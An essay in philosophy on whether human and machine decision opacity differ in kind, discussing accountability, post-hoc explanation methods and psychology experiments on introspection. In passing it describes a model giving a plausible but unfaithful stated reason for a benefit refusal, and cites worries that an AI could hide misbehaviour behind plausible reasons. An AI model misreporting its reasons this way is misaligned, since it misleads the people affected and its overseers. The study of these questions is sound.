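# Human and Machine Opacity: Do They Differ in Kind, and What Follows for Accountability?

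## What opacity, reasons and accountability mean

People who make decisions about others usually have to give reasons. Psychologists and philosophers have long doubted that the reasons people give are the ones that moved them, and researchers now raise the same doubt about machine-learning systems, which extract patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. This problem is usually called opacity. A decision is opaque when the people who need to know what produced it cannot find out, or cannot understand what they find. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether human and machine opacity differ in kind or only in degree. The disagreement matters because courts, tribunals and ombudsmen hold decision-makers to account largely by asking them for reasons.

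Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies for disability benefit and encloses a letter from her family doctor. The agency sends a refusal letter that gives "insufficient medical evidence" as the only reason. An officer may have read the file, decided to refuse the claim and typed those words. Or the agency may have run the file through a model, trained by a contractor on old claims, which produced both the refusal and the same words. The letter is identical in both cases. Either way, the claimant will want to know what led to the refusal and whether it was right, and if it was wrong, she will want somebody to answer for it.

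### Opacity

Several things can keep the claimant from understanding the decision. The agency may know how it reached the decision but not disclose it. It may publish its method in statistical notation that she cannot read. Or the model may be so large that nobody, including the contractor's engineers, can trace how her file led to a refusal. Jenna Burrell's paper on machine learning, *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), distinguishes these situations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, list Burrell's three sources of opacity as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and the size or complexity of the model.

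Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity need different remedies. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a statistics course or a hired expert makes up for lack of expertise. Neither helps much with complexity, since the agency could give the country's best engineers every number in the model and they might still be unable to explain the refusal. An officer's decision can be opaque in the same three ways, through a confidential instruction to cut approvals, a letter in legal jargon, or a brain that no one can read. Only complexity seriously raises the question of whether people and machines differ, because agencies kept secrets and wrote in jargon long before they had models.

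Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. He calls opacity shallow when the person affected does not know how a system reached its output but the institution could find out. He calls it standard, or "black box", opacity when the experts do not know either and cannot find out even after research. His "deep opacity" concerns privacy and means that nobody can say in advance what future analysis will extract from a set of data.

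Most later writers start from a definition in the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was writing about simulations, where a scientist puts in a model of, say, a fluid and gets a result through more computing steps than anyone could check. He calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if it has at least one epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it matters to knowing that the result is sound, and Humphreys allows that what counts will vary with the kind of process. In his stronger sense, a process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all of those elements.

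This is a demanding standard for transparency. One missing element is enough to make a process opaque, so many ordinary processes are opaque to many people. The officer's decision is almost certainly opaque to the claimant, and it may be opaque to the officer as well. Humphreys's definition also makes opacity a relation, since a process can only be opaque to someone at some time.

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people differ in what they know about a process and what they want from it, so they will not agree on which elements are relevant. The claimant wants to know whether anyone considered her doctor's letter. An auditor may care only whether refusals are more common in some regions than in others, so a process that is opaque to her may be clear enough to him. Greif also cautions that "essentially" refers to a real limit on what a given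 kind of mind can do with the means it realistically has, not to a logical impossibility or a property of the process by itself.

Hatherley and colleagues borrow Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity is the inability of experts to say how the training data produced the model's parameters, the numerical settings that fix its behaviour. Inference opacity is their inability to say why a particular input led to a particular output. The claimant's complaint is about inference, whereas someone who suspects that the old claims were themselves unfair has a complaint about training.

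### Causes and reasons

Even with a full causal history of the refusal, the claimant may be dissatisfied. Müller, who uses the example of a bank refusing a credit card, holds that people who ask "why?" about such a decision want a justification in terms of reasons as well as a causal explanation. He cites Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's revision of Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to an agent who has no access to the steps of its *justification* and cannot survey them all.

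*Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out how philosophers of action usually divide reasons further. A justifying reason (the entry's word is "normative") is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone in fact acts. In the entry's example, a Chancellor brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, and this is a justifying reason for it. But a corrupt Chancellor might bring it in to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which would be her motivating reason but would not justify the tax. The entry also recognises reasons that explain an action but neither count in favour of it nor motivated the person who acted.

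Suppose the agency's rules require a specialist's report, and the claimant sent the officer only a letter from her family doctor. The missing report is a justifying reason to refuse. If the officer refused because of it, it was also her motivating reason, and her refusal letter gives her actual reason. But perhaps she decided to refuse during a phone call, because she thought the claimant sounded too cheerful to be in pain, and then searched the file for a reason to write down. In that case "insufficient medical evidence" is true, but it is a post-hoc rationalisation, a reason given after a decision that makes the decision look sensible but did not produce it. Or perhaps the missing report did lead her to refuse, but only because she was tired. Her tiredness is then a cause of the refusal, but not her reason for it.

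The reverse can also happen, when a stated reason is the real one but not a good one. Suppose the claimant did send the specialist's report, but it is waiting in a queue at the agency's scanning office. Most philosophers hold that only facts can be justifying reasons, and it is not a fact that the medical evidence was insufficient, so the officer had no such reason to refuse. (Some philosophers would say she had a "subjective" reason, something she believed that made the refusal reasonable from her point of view.) Her letter is still honest, because the apparent gap in the evidence is what moved her to refuse.

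Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the decision. The officer who refused the claim because of a cheerful voice gave an unfaithful reason, while the officer who refused it because the report was stuck in the queue gave a faithful one. The model's stated reason, "insufficient medical evidence", is faithful if the missing report caused the refusal. It is unfaithful if the cause was the claimant's postcode, which could have affected the result because officers in her region used to refuse more people and the contractor trained the model on their decisions. In that case, the model produced the reason only because that phrase most often went with refusals in the old files.

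An engineer can investigate which of these happened without first settling whether a model acts for reasons at all, which is a hard question. Some philosophers think motivating reasons are mental states or their contents. On their view, a model without a mind would have no motivating reasons, and its behavior would only have causes. Others will ask whether a model can occupy the first-person standpoint, which means settling what to think or do by weighing reasons.

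The term "post-hoc" has a second use that is easy to confuse with rationalisation. Computer scientists apply it to methods that approximate how an opaque model works from its record of inputs and outputs, for instance by marking the passages of a file that most affected the result. Critics call the results mere rationalisations. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend the methods, quote the strictest critic, Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, making the original unnecessary. She is right about complete faithfulness, but approximations can be more or less faithful, and her argument does not rule them out.

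Hatherley and colleagues agree with the critics that explaining how a model arrived at its output does not show that anyone ought to accept the output. They add that this is true of explanations in general. Even a flawless record of the officer's thinking would not show that the refusal was right.

### Accountability

Finally, the claimant wants somebody to answer for the decision, which is what "accountability" means here. Writers on government have used the word so loosely that it can stand for almost any virtue in an institution. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), criticises this loose use and defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

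In the benefit case, the actor might be the officer or the agency, since Bovens lets an organisation fill the role. The forum might be a tribunal, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee. Accountability requires every part of the relation. If the agency posts the model's code on its website, it has been transparent, but Bovens would say it has not yet been accountable, because no particular forum has the job of examining the code. He treats publication only as a very important precondition of accountability. Consulting disability groups before buying the model would not count either, because accountability in his sense concerns conduct that has already taken place.

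Accountability includes both answerability and liability. Answerability means being open to a demand for one's reasons, and liability means having to bear consequences, such as punishment or a duty to compensate. Bovens connects "answerability" with the stage at which the forum questions the actor. A more recent chapter from Cambridge University Press, *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, uses the word for the previous stage, at which the actor gives its reasons. The difference matters little, because a demand for reasons is inadequate if it allows no follow-up questions. Bovens counts fines, disciplinary measures, civil remedies and criminal penalties as consequences, along with informal ones such as a ruined reputation. He insists that consequences must be possible, though they need not follow in any given case, because without that possibility the actor is only providing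 information.

In practice, one often occurs without the other. In many countries, an ombudsman can question the agency closely but has no power to punish it. An agency can also settle a claim and pay the arrears without ever telling anyone why it first refused.

It is often unclear who the actor is. Many officials contribute to decisions in large organisations, and Bovens, following Dennis Thompson, calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole accountable, without working out which official did what. It can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below. Or it can judge each official by his or her actual contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate option. These options were in use before agencies had models, and they also apply to decisions involving models, because a forum can call the agency to account whether an officer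 or a model produced the letter. Responsibility can also be symbolic, as when someone answers for a refusal only because she signed it, although she neither made nor controlled the decision.

### What a difference in kind would be

If investigators could read everything that went on in the officer's head and in the model's computation, and could explain both to the claimant in plain words, some differences between the two refusals would disappear. If the model had seemed more mysterious only because it was harder to read, that was a difference of degree. A difference in kind would remain however transparent the officer or the model became.

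There are three main candidates. One is *access*, meaning what anyone can find out about the decision and how. An engineer can rerun the model on the same file without the doctor's letter, but nobody can have the officer decide again with her memory of the first reading erased. The officer can say what she was thinking, though her report may be unreliable. Access is an awkward candidate because greater transparency improves it. It can support a difference in kind only if something about one side, but not the other, can never be known (Humphreys's essential opacity), or if one side contains something to be found, such as a motivating reason, that the other lacks.

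Another candidate is *commitment*, or whether a stated reason binds whoever gives it. Suppose the officer explains that "insufficient medical evidence" meant the lack of a specialist's report. If the claimant then sends one, the officer must reconsider or say what else is missing. She must also treat the next claimant with the same gap in his file the same way, or explain why his case differs. The question is whether a reason stated by the model creates the same obligations, and if it does, whether they bind the model or only the agency that sent the letter.

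The last candidate is *standing*, or whether anyone can call the decision-maker itself to answer. Müller comes close to both commitment and standing when he remarks that nobody expects an AI system to "explain its reasoning", because that would take far more moral autonomy than people now attribute to such systems. For now, he thinks, people want the humans who use a system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. An essay from the United Nations University focuses instead on contestation, arguing that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and, with persistence, overturn it, but that this becomes largely illusory when an algorithm handles millions of decisions a day. As it stands, this objection is about speed and volume. A slower system with a well-staffed appeals office would meet much of it, so it does not by itself establish a difference in kind.

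The candidates are independent. Someone could believe that investigators will one day understand models better than they understand people, and still deny that a model can commit itself to anything.

One can also reject all three and hold that human and machine opacity differ only in degree. This view often goes with the equal-opacity argument, that AI should not face a higher standard of transparency because human decision-makers are just as opaque. On this point, both Müller and Hatherley and colleagues cite John Zerilli and others (2019), who argue that critics of AI apply a double standard. But the two claims are separate. Writing about the growth of data, Müller observes that a large enough increase along a gradual scale can produce an entirely different state, as when weight is added to a bridge until it collapses. Someone who sees only a difference of degree between the officer and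 the model could still want stricter rules for the model if that difference were large enough.

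## The argument that humans and machines are equally opaque

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, gave the equal-opacity argument the form that its critics usually attack. They accept that transparency is worth having. Their worry is that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Some proposals for regulating AI would then set the bar higher than is necessary or helpful. In steps, the argument runs:

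1. AI systems that nobody can fully explain are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. An explanation that cites beliefs and aims is enough for a human decision.
3. An explanation of a kind that is enough for human decisions is also enough for the decisions of AI systems.
4. So it is a mistake to demand that AI systems be more transparent than people.

The case for the first premise is mostly about people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument but summarises this part of it fairly. The reasons people give are often post-hoc rationalisations, and many decisions rest on hunches whose origins nobody can see. An AI system can also produce plausible reasons after the fact, so it can be made transparent in every way that a person is.

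The second premise draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means explaining and predicting its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. People do this with each other all the time. If the benefits officer says that she refused the claim because she believed a specialist's report was missing and wanted to follow the rules, the claimant can send the report or argue that the rules do not require one. A list of the neurons that fired while the officer read the file would be more complete but useless to the claimant.

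Zerilli and colleagues argue that the same is true of machines. If the model refuses the claim, the agency should give an explanation like the officer's, such as "the file contained no specialist's report", rather than describe the model's architecture. Such an explanation need not imply that the model believes or wants anything.

### Are machines as transparent as people?

The first premise is a comparison, so evidence about people alone cannot establish it. Suppose officers misstate their reasons in three refusals out of ten, and the model's stated reasons are wrong in six out of ten. Officers would be opaque, often badly so, but the premise would still be false. The answer may also vary with the type of decision. An officer who checks a list of required documents probably knows why she refused a claim, while one who has to judge whether a claimant is exaggerating pain may not. A further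 complication, which psychologists have tested, is that people sometimes change their later conduct to match reasons they have given, even invented ones.

For machines, much depends on where the explanation comes from. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single decision, such as the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim. It makes many slightly altered copies of her file, runs them through the model and records which alterations change the result. It then fits a much simpler model to those results, a weighted sum in which each feature of the file counts for or against the claim. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.

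Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, object that these weights hold only for one file and others close to it. A straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot stay close to the curve everywhere. The next claimant may therefore get an explanation with quite different weights, although the same model refused them both. Babic and colleagues call such an explanation a rationalisation.

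They make the same complaint about SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a result among the features that went into it. The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, and they illustrate it with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob. If she orders the car, it costs 10 dollars, and Bob adds another 10 by joining her. If Bob orders it, it costs 15 dollars, and Alice adds 5. Averaged over the two cases, Alice's contribution is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50, which add up to the 20-dollar fare. SHAP approximates the same calculation for the features of a file. This is a reasonable way to divide a total, but it does not show the steps the model took to reach it.

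Babic and colleagues add that nothing like a belief or a desire can emerge from methods like LIME and SHAP, so these methods cannot supply the kind of explanation Dennett describes. This seems an inadequate reply to Zerilli and colleagues, who ask only for an *analogous* explanation. The roughness of LIME and SHAP does not refute the first premise either, since the officer's account of her own reasons may be just as rough.

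Defenders of the argument have suggested prediction as a common measure for comparing humans and machines. By this measure, a model's explanations are good enough if they help people predict its outputs at least as well as human decision-makers' explanations help people predict theirs. Current methods of explaining models do poorly on this test. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports several studies in which participants saw explanations of this type and became no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. But the comparison also requires measuring how well an officer's stated reasons predict her next ten decisions. Until someone does that, the first premise is unproven, though it could well be true of some decisions and some models.

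### Is what suffices for people enough for machines?

Hill's version of the argument has two premises. The first is that people and AI systems are equally transparent, and the second is that equal transparency would make the demand for more transparency mistaken. He is willing to grant the first but rejects the second, because he thinks the danger lies in the part of the process that stays hidden. In people, he argues, that part is stable, safe and much the same from one person to the next. It evolved slowly and in similar environments, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and are programmed with different goals.

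Hill's most dramatic example comes from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who consider AI a threat to human survival. They fear that a system might fulfill its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. Hill points out that no human decision-maker would do that, however little we know about what goes on in human brains. Even if the system could cite plausible reasons for its decisions, that would be no comfort, because the reasons would help to hide what was going wrong.

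Zerilli and colleagues also apply the argument to racial and other bias, which they say is not unique to machines. They suggest that compulsory software upgrades could do for AI what compulsory continuing education does for professionals. Hill thinks this is a powerful reply if machines merely repeat human prejudice, but he worries that they will also develop new forms of it and new ways of concealing it. An auditor who suspects benefits officers of prejudice has a good idea of which groups to check. She would be less likely to check whether the model refuses people whose doctors use an old letter template, even if those doctors mostly work in poor districts.

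Hill probably overstates how uniform people are. Babic and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kahneman and others on "noise", the unexplained variation in human judgements, which organisations can reduce but rarely eliminate. Two officers may well decide the same file differently. A single model used nationwide could be more uniform than the officers it replaced, but any fault in it would affect every claimant.

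Hill's account of the danger also does not establish that transparency is the remedy. If hidden processes are dangerous because they are new and changeable, we have reason to watch them more closely, but we could do this by testing them at length or by limiting what they may decide. Hill would also need to show that the dangers he has in mind would escape testing but show up on inspection. That may be true of a hidden form of discrimination that nobody thought to test for, but he does not argue for it in general.

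Hill treats the difference between humans and AI as one of degree, although the fact that a model could become fully transparent and remain just as changeable might suggest a difference in kind. He writes that perhaps no relevant difference would remain if there were only one sort of opaque AI, and it had evolved as slowly as people did and proved as predictable under long observation. He also imagines new kinds of humans who evolved as fast as AI does and might be as indifferent to human concerns, and says that we should not entrust our decisions to them either. What matters to him is the "degree" to which the hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe. The difference therefore depends on how people have built AI systems so far and how long they have observed them, and a cautious enough industry could eliminate it.

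Other philosophers defend a double standard by arguing that when an artefact malfunctions because of a technical detail, only an explanation at the level of its design will make the defect intelligible. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, so that cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. "The car took the moon for a traffic light" is a good explanation in Dennett's style, and it might satisfy a passenger. But an engineer who has to prevent the next mistake needs to know what in the design made this one possible.

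One could argue that the same rule applies to people and machines, which is to explain a decision by reasons when the decision-maker is working properly and by mechanisms when it is not. If an officer's decisions became erratic after a head injury, for example, her colleagues would stop asking about her beliefs and aims and send her to a neurologist. I find the rule reasonable, but in practice it does not treat officers and models equally.

 

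If the model refuses a claim because it misread a date of birth, the refusal looks like any other, so the agency may not know that anything is broken until it examines the mechanism. The same fault will recur in every file with a date in that format. This is a good reason to give engineers and auditors access to the design, but a weaker reason to send it to the claimant, who can do little with it. Zerilli and colleagues seem to be right on that last point.

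The same defenders of a double standard give another reason only in passing, which is that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. An agency would wrong its officers by making them wear brain scanners or hand over their diaries. Inspecting a model's parameters violates nobody's privacy, although the data used to train it may raise privacy concerns.

This point deserves more attention than it gets because it undermines the second premise. Perhaps people accept thin explanations from one another because getting more would be intrusive or impossible, not because thin explanations are good enough. If so, we can infer little from that tolerance about what to accept from machines, which we can examine further with less difficulty or intrusion. The point is limited, however, because an officer's grounds for refusing a claim, unlike her diary, are official business, and tribunals can already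 demand them.

### Do organisations owe people an explanation?

A different criticism starts from what the agency owes the claimant. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power must be justified by public reason, meaning reasons that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could all accept. Some philosophers derive a strict legal duty from this idea. An organisation that automates decisions about people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities would have to show that it can explain and justify those decisions.

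On this view, the opacity of the human mind does not excuse opacity in AI, because the equal-opacity argument compares one brain with one neural network and leaves out the procedures around human decisions. An official deciding a claim works under published rules, a supervisor may check her decision letter, and the claimant can appeal to a tribunal, which hears both sides and gives its own written reasons. These procedures make up for much of what an official cannot or will not say about her own thinking.

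One reply draws on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for a long time without understanding how they work, and few people think this was illegitimate. Public reason required good reasons for using a medical tool and a chance to challenge the decision to use it, but never a full account of how the tool works. Existing institutions can provide both the reasons and the chance to challenge. A new diagnostic model may have to pass an ethics board, several stages of clinical trials and a regulator's review. In Canada, a province may then assess its costs and benefits before paying for it, and the doctor who uses it must still meet professional and legal standards of care.

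A tool might pass all of these checks, perform well for years on very different groups of patients, and give better results than the average doctor. If a SHAP analysis then produced a bizarre list of the features behind its recommendations, that would be a good reason for more research and perhaps another audit, but not obviously a reason to withdraw the tool and let patients do worse. People who argue this way defend at least lower-risk tools, and they want approval to require stronger evidence than it often does now.

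The reply works well against a general ban on opaque tools, but it is a weaker answer to the warehouse worker. A clinical trial gives a reason for using a tool on patients in general, whereas she wants to know why the agency refused her in particular. Even if the model is certified as right in 94 cases out of 100, she cannot tell whether hers is one of the six it gets wrong. A patient also usually wants the same thing as her doctor and can decline the treatment, while a benefit claimant cannot opt out of a refusal.

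Still, both sides of this dispute have shifted their focus from minds to institutions, which weakens any claim that human and machine opacity differ deeply. An agency can put a model under published rules, have a supervisor check its letters, and let a tribunal hear appeals. An agency that fails to do this is as much at fault as one that leaves an officer unsupervised.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

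Babic and colleagues agree with Zerilli and colleagues that the human mind is much like a black box. They conclude that people should stop looking for the hidden causes of a decision and ask whether it was justified. In terms from the philosophy of action, methods such as LIME are meant to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. A justification needs only justifying reasons, which people can give without knowing how the model works. Babic and colleagues call a system justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for the way its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

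The argument includes an analogy with appeal courts. An American appeals judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She does not try to find out whether the trial judge favors the police because he used to be a prosecutor.

They apply this to a queue for kidney transplants, where a patient called Tom asks why an algorithm placed him so low. A list of weights from LIME would not answer his question, they say, because the method does not track moral considerations. Somebody has to consider how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many good years he and the others could expect to gain. Some considerations, such as race, may have to be excluded whatever the consequences.

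Suppose the queue has 100 patients. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the last 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is number 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place, and the problem is clear without knowing how the model works. They leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the outcomes or both. A lottery might be a fair way to hand out scarce vaccines in an emergency but a bad way to allocate organs in ordinary times.

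Two of their examples suggest that causes matter more than they acknowledge. One is an otherwise fair and transparent algorithm for allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding an algorithm does not always make people trust it. But people lose trust in this algorithm because they learn how it works. If only a handful of patients drove red sports cars, the pattern of outcomes might never have revealed the rule.

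The other example is in a footnote, where they concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court. A bribed judge can write an excellent opinion, so if only the quality of the stated reasons counted, the bribe would be irrelevant. It matters because we also care about what led the judge to the decision, at least when it should have had no influence.

The benefit claim raises the same difficulty. If the specialist's report was missing and the rules required it, "insufficient medical evidence" justifies the refusal, even if the claimant's postcode actually caused the model to refuse the claim. The agency could discover that postcodes were affecting results by comparing regions over thousands of decisions, and Babic and colleagues recommend examining outcomes this way. But this claimant could not learn from the comparison whether her own postcode had caused her refusal.

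Whether a person or a model gives the justification affects accountability. Babic and colleagues say that justifications should in general not be automated, because facts about what most people prefer cannot settle what is right. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also rank justifiability above transparency, as a better way to achieve fairness, trust and contestability. But they define it as the ability of an *algorithm* to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. If a person has to give the justification, somebody at the agency must examine the refusal and be prepared to defend it. If the model gives it, the agency could send out thousands of well-argued letters that no official has read.

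Babic and colleagues recognize that this would be a loss, because a duty to justify forces the decision-maker to say something that others can challenge and gives people an occasion to stop and think. It can also show respect to someone who has been turned down. But they warn that a justification can equally placate people and suppress criticism, in which case it is not worth having.

### Does explanation improve decisions?

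Buijsman thinks giving up on explanation is a mistake. The philosopher Alex John London, one of his opponents, makes a medical version of the equal-opacity argument. London argues that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so there is no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. He adds that hospitals harm patients if they choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

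Buijsman first answers London in terms of results, the standard London himself uses. In high-stakes settings a person usually decides what to do with the system's outputs, so accurate outputs help only if that person uses them well, and often people do not. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. Those without help scored 55.5 per cent, and those with help 53.9 per cent. When participants disagreed with the system, they stuck to their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

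People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. These experiments are strong evidence against the assumption that a more accurate system leads to better decisions.

Buijsman acknowledges that there is little evidence that explanations would solve the problem. When researchers added scores for the importance of each feature, or descriptions of what would have changed the result, people's decisions improved little or not at all. He replies that these additions did not make the systems any easier to understand, so the studies cannot show how real understanding would affect decisions. That is plausible, but if every explanation that fails to help is judged not to be a real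 explanation, no experiment could count against his view.

He has some positive evidence. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the system's answer easier to check reduced over-reliance and improved results. In a study by Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and gave the others explanations as well. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped.

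Explanations may matter more after the decision. The claimant can correct a wrong date of birth if she knows which data the agency used, but she can't object to the reasoning unless she knows what it was. Buijsman grants that if an opaque system still produces better results when all of this is taken into account, its outcomes give no reason to reject it.

His other arguments concern procedure, and he takes them mainly from other philosophers. Kate Vredenburgh, for example, defends a right to informed self-advocacy because people need to understand the rules that govern them in order to plan their lives and to hold someone responsible when things go wrong. Others appeal to autonomy or to the legitimacy of power in a democracy. These arguments concern what people can do for themselves, so they would apply even if the opaque system and the explainable one gave the same results.

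Buijsman concludes that the final decision must be explainable, but the AI system need not be. He describes a sepsis tool that suggests which tests to run. Doctors make the diagnosis and can explain it by the test results. In another of his examples, taken from a different paper by Zerilli and his three co-authors, a health insurer uses AI to approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. The benefits agency could do the same. The model would approve the clear cases, and an officer who had never seen its output would decide the rest, so every refused claimant could ask a person for reasons.

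The equal-opacity argument also applies here, because the officer's reasons may be invented. Buijsman answers that people explain themselves imperfectly, but others can still examine the explanation and decide whether they agree with it. He suspects that people began giving reasons because doing so improves joint decisions. But others can examine a model's reasons too. If the claimant finds the missing report and the model still refuses her, she learns that its stated reason was unfaithful. She would learn the same about an officer who went on refusing because of a cheerful voice on the telephone. For the officer's reasons to be worth more, they must do something that the model's do not, such as bind the officer in later cases, and an argument from opacity alone cannot establish that they do.

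### Which premises carry the conclusion

Even if people and models were equally opaque, it would not follow that both should face the same standard. That conclusion also depends on two claims about how we ought to treat decision-makers: that thin explanations are good enough for human decisions, and that what is good enough for people is good enough for machines. Both do badly as general rules when tested on cases. We may reasonably ask more of a decision-maker that is new, changes quickly, can repeat one error in thousands of files and has no privacy to lose, even if its opacity does not differ in kind from a person's.

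Reasoning alone cannot settle the first premise's comparison between officers and models. The comparison depends on how often people misstate what moved them, whether stating a reason changes what they do next, and how often a model's stated reason matches what produced its output. A critic who assumes that officers usually know their own reasons is guessing, and so is a defender who assumes that they usually do not. Psychologists have studied the human half of the comparison for decades.

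## Experiments on whether people know their own reasons

Much of the doubt about whether people know their own reasons goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier experiments and added several of their own. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When we explain why we did something, we may feel that we are looking inward and finding the cause. On their account, we are instead using general beliefs about why people do things to pick a plausible cause, and our explanation is correct only when that cause happens to be the actual one.

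### Causes that people miss

In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone said no when asked whether it could have had an effect. Position also affected choices in a survey of 378 people that used four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with smell.

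In another experiment, 81 psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. One pair was "ocean–moon", and students who had learned it were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports were a poor guide to the pairs' actual effects, since for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as the pairs could have influenced.

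People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In a third experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage describing the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage thought it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. We would expect this if both groups were relying on general beliefs about what makes a story moving.

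These experiments show that people can be badly wrong about what influenced them, even when they know about both the influence and their own response, but not how often this happens. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations where they expected mistakes, although they add that they predicted the effects no better than their participants did. The stocking results also describe a group rather than any one shopper. Some people would have chosen the rightmost pair wherever it lay, and the results don't identify them.

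Other psychologists soon criticised the work. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review selective and argued that the new experiments did not rule out demand characteristics, the cues that suggest to participants what the researcher wants. For instance, a shopper who thinks she is taking part in a survey about quality has an obvious reason to talk about quality. Others reanalysed one of the related studies and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

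*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent philosophical criticism, argues that sceptics have mistaken the psychological causes of a decision process for the process itself, which is what introspection is about. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and the last pair strikes her as the sheerest. The pair's position may have caused this impression, but the impression is what moved her. She is wrong about the stockings and about what affected her, but she may still be right about her motivating reason. The tired benefits officer was in the same position. Her tiredness made a difference, but her reason for refusing the claim was the missing report.

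Given this distinction, more of what people say about themselves can be true than sceptics usually allow, but that is less comforting for the claimant. If an officer finds a file unconvincing because it is the last one before lunch, her stated reason may be sincere, and even faithful as far as it goes, but the claimant has still lost the benefit because of the time of day.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual explanations that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He laid the photographs face down and used sleight of hand to pass the participant the face she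 had not chosen. She then picked it up and explained why she had chosen it.

Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of the 354 swapped trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to 26 per cent at most. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had unlimited time. Unlimited time helped a little, but even when the two faces were also quite different, people noticed at once in no more than 27 per cent of trials. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people were merely reluctant to say something odd had happened. The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. Johansson's dissertation, *Choice Blindness* (2006), reports experiments on the taste and smell of two consumer products in which people detected no more than a third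 of the swaps.

Some of the explanations were plainly invented. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say that he liked her dark hair. Others referred to the original choice. One participant said he had chosen a woman because she smiled, though the woman in the photograph he was holding looked solemn. Many explanations were too general to classify because they would have suited either face. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between those and the others.

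The experiment shows that people often fail to notice a swapped outcome, but they may still have had a good reason for the original choice. The man who talked about dark hair may have picked the blonde woman for her eyes, lost track of which face he had picked, and then answered a question that rested on a false assumption. The result therefore does not establish the radical interpretation that Johansson and colleagues mention, that people normally invent their reasons and that truthful reporting is what needs proof. The researchers say that their results allow no conclusion about the mechanism.

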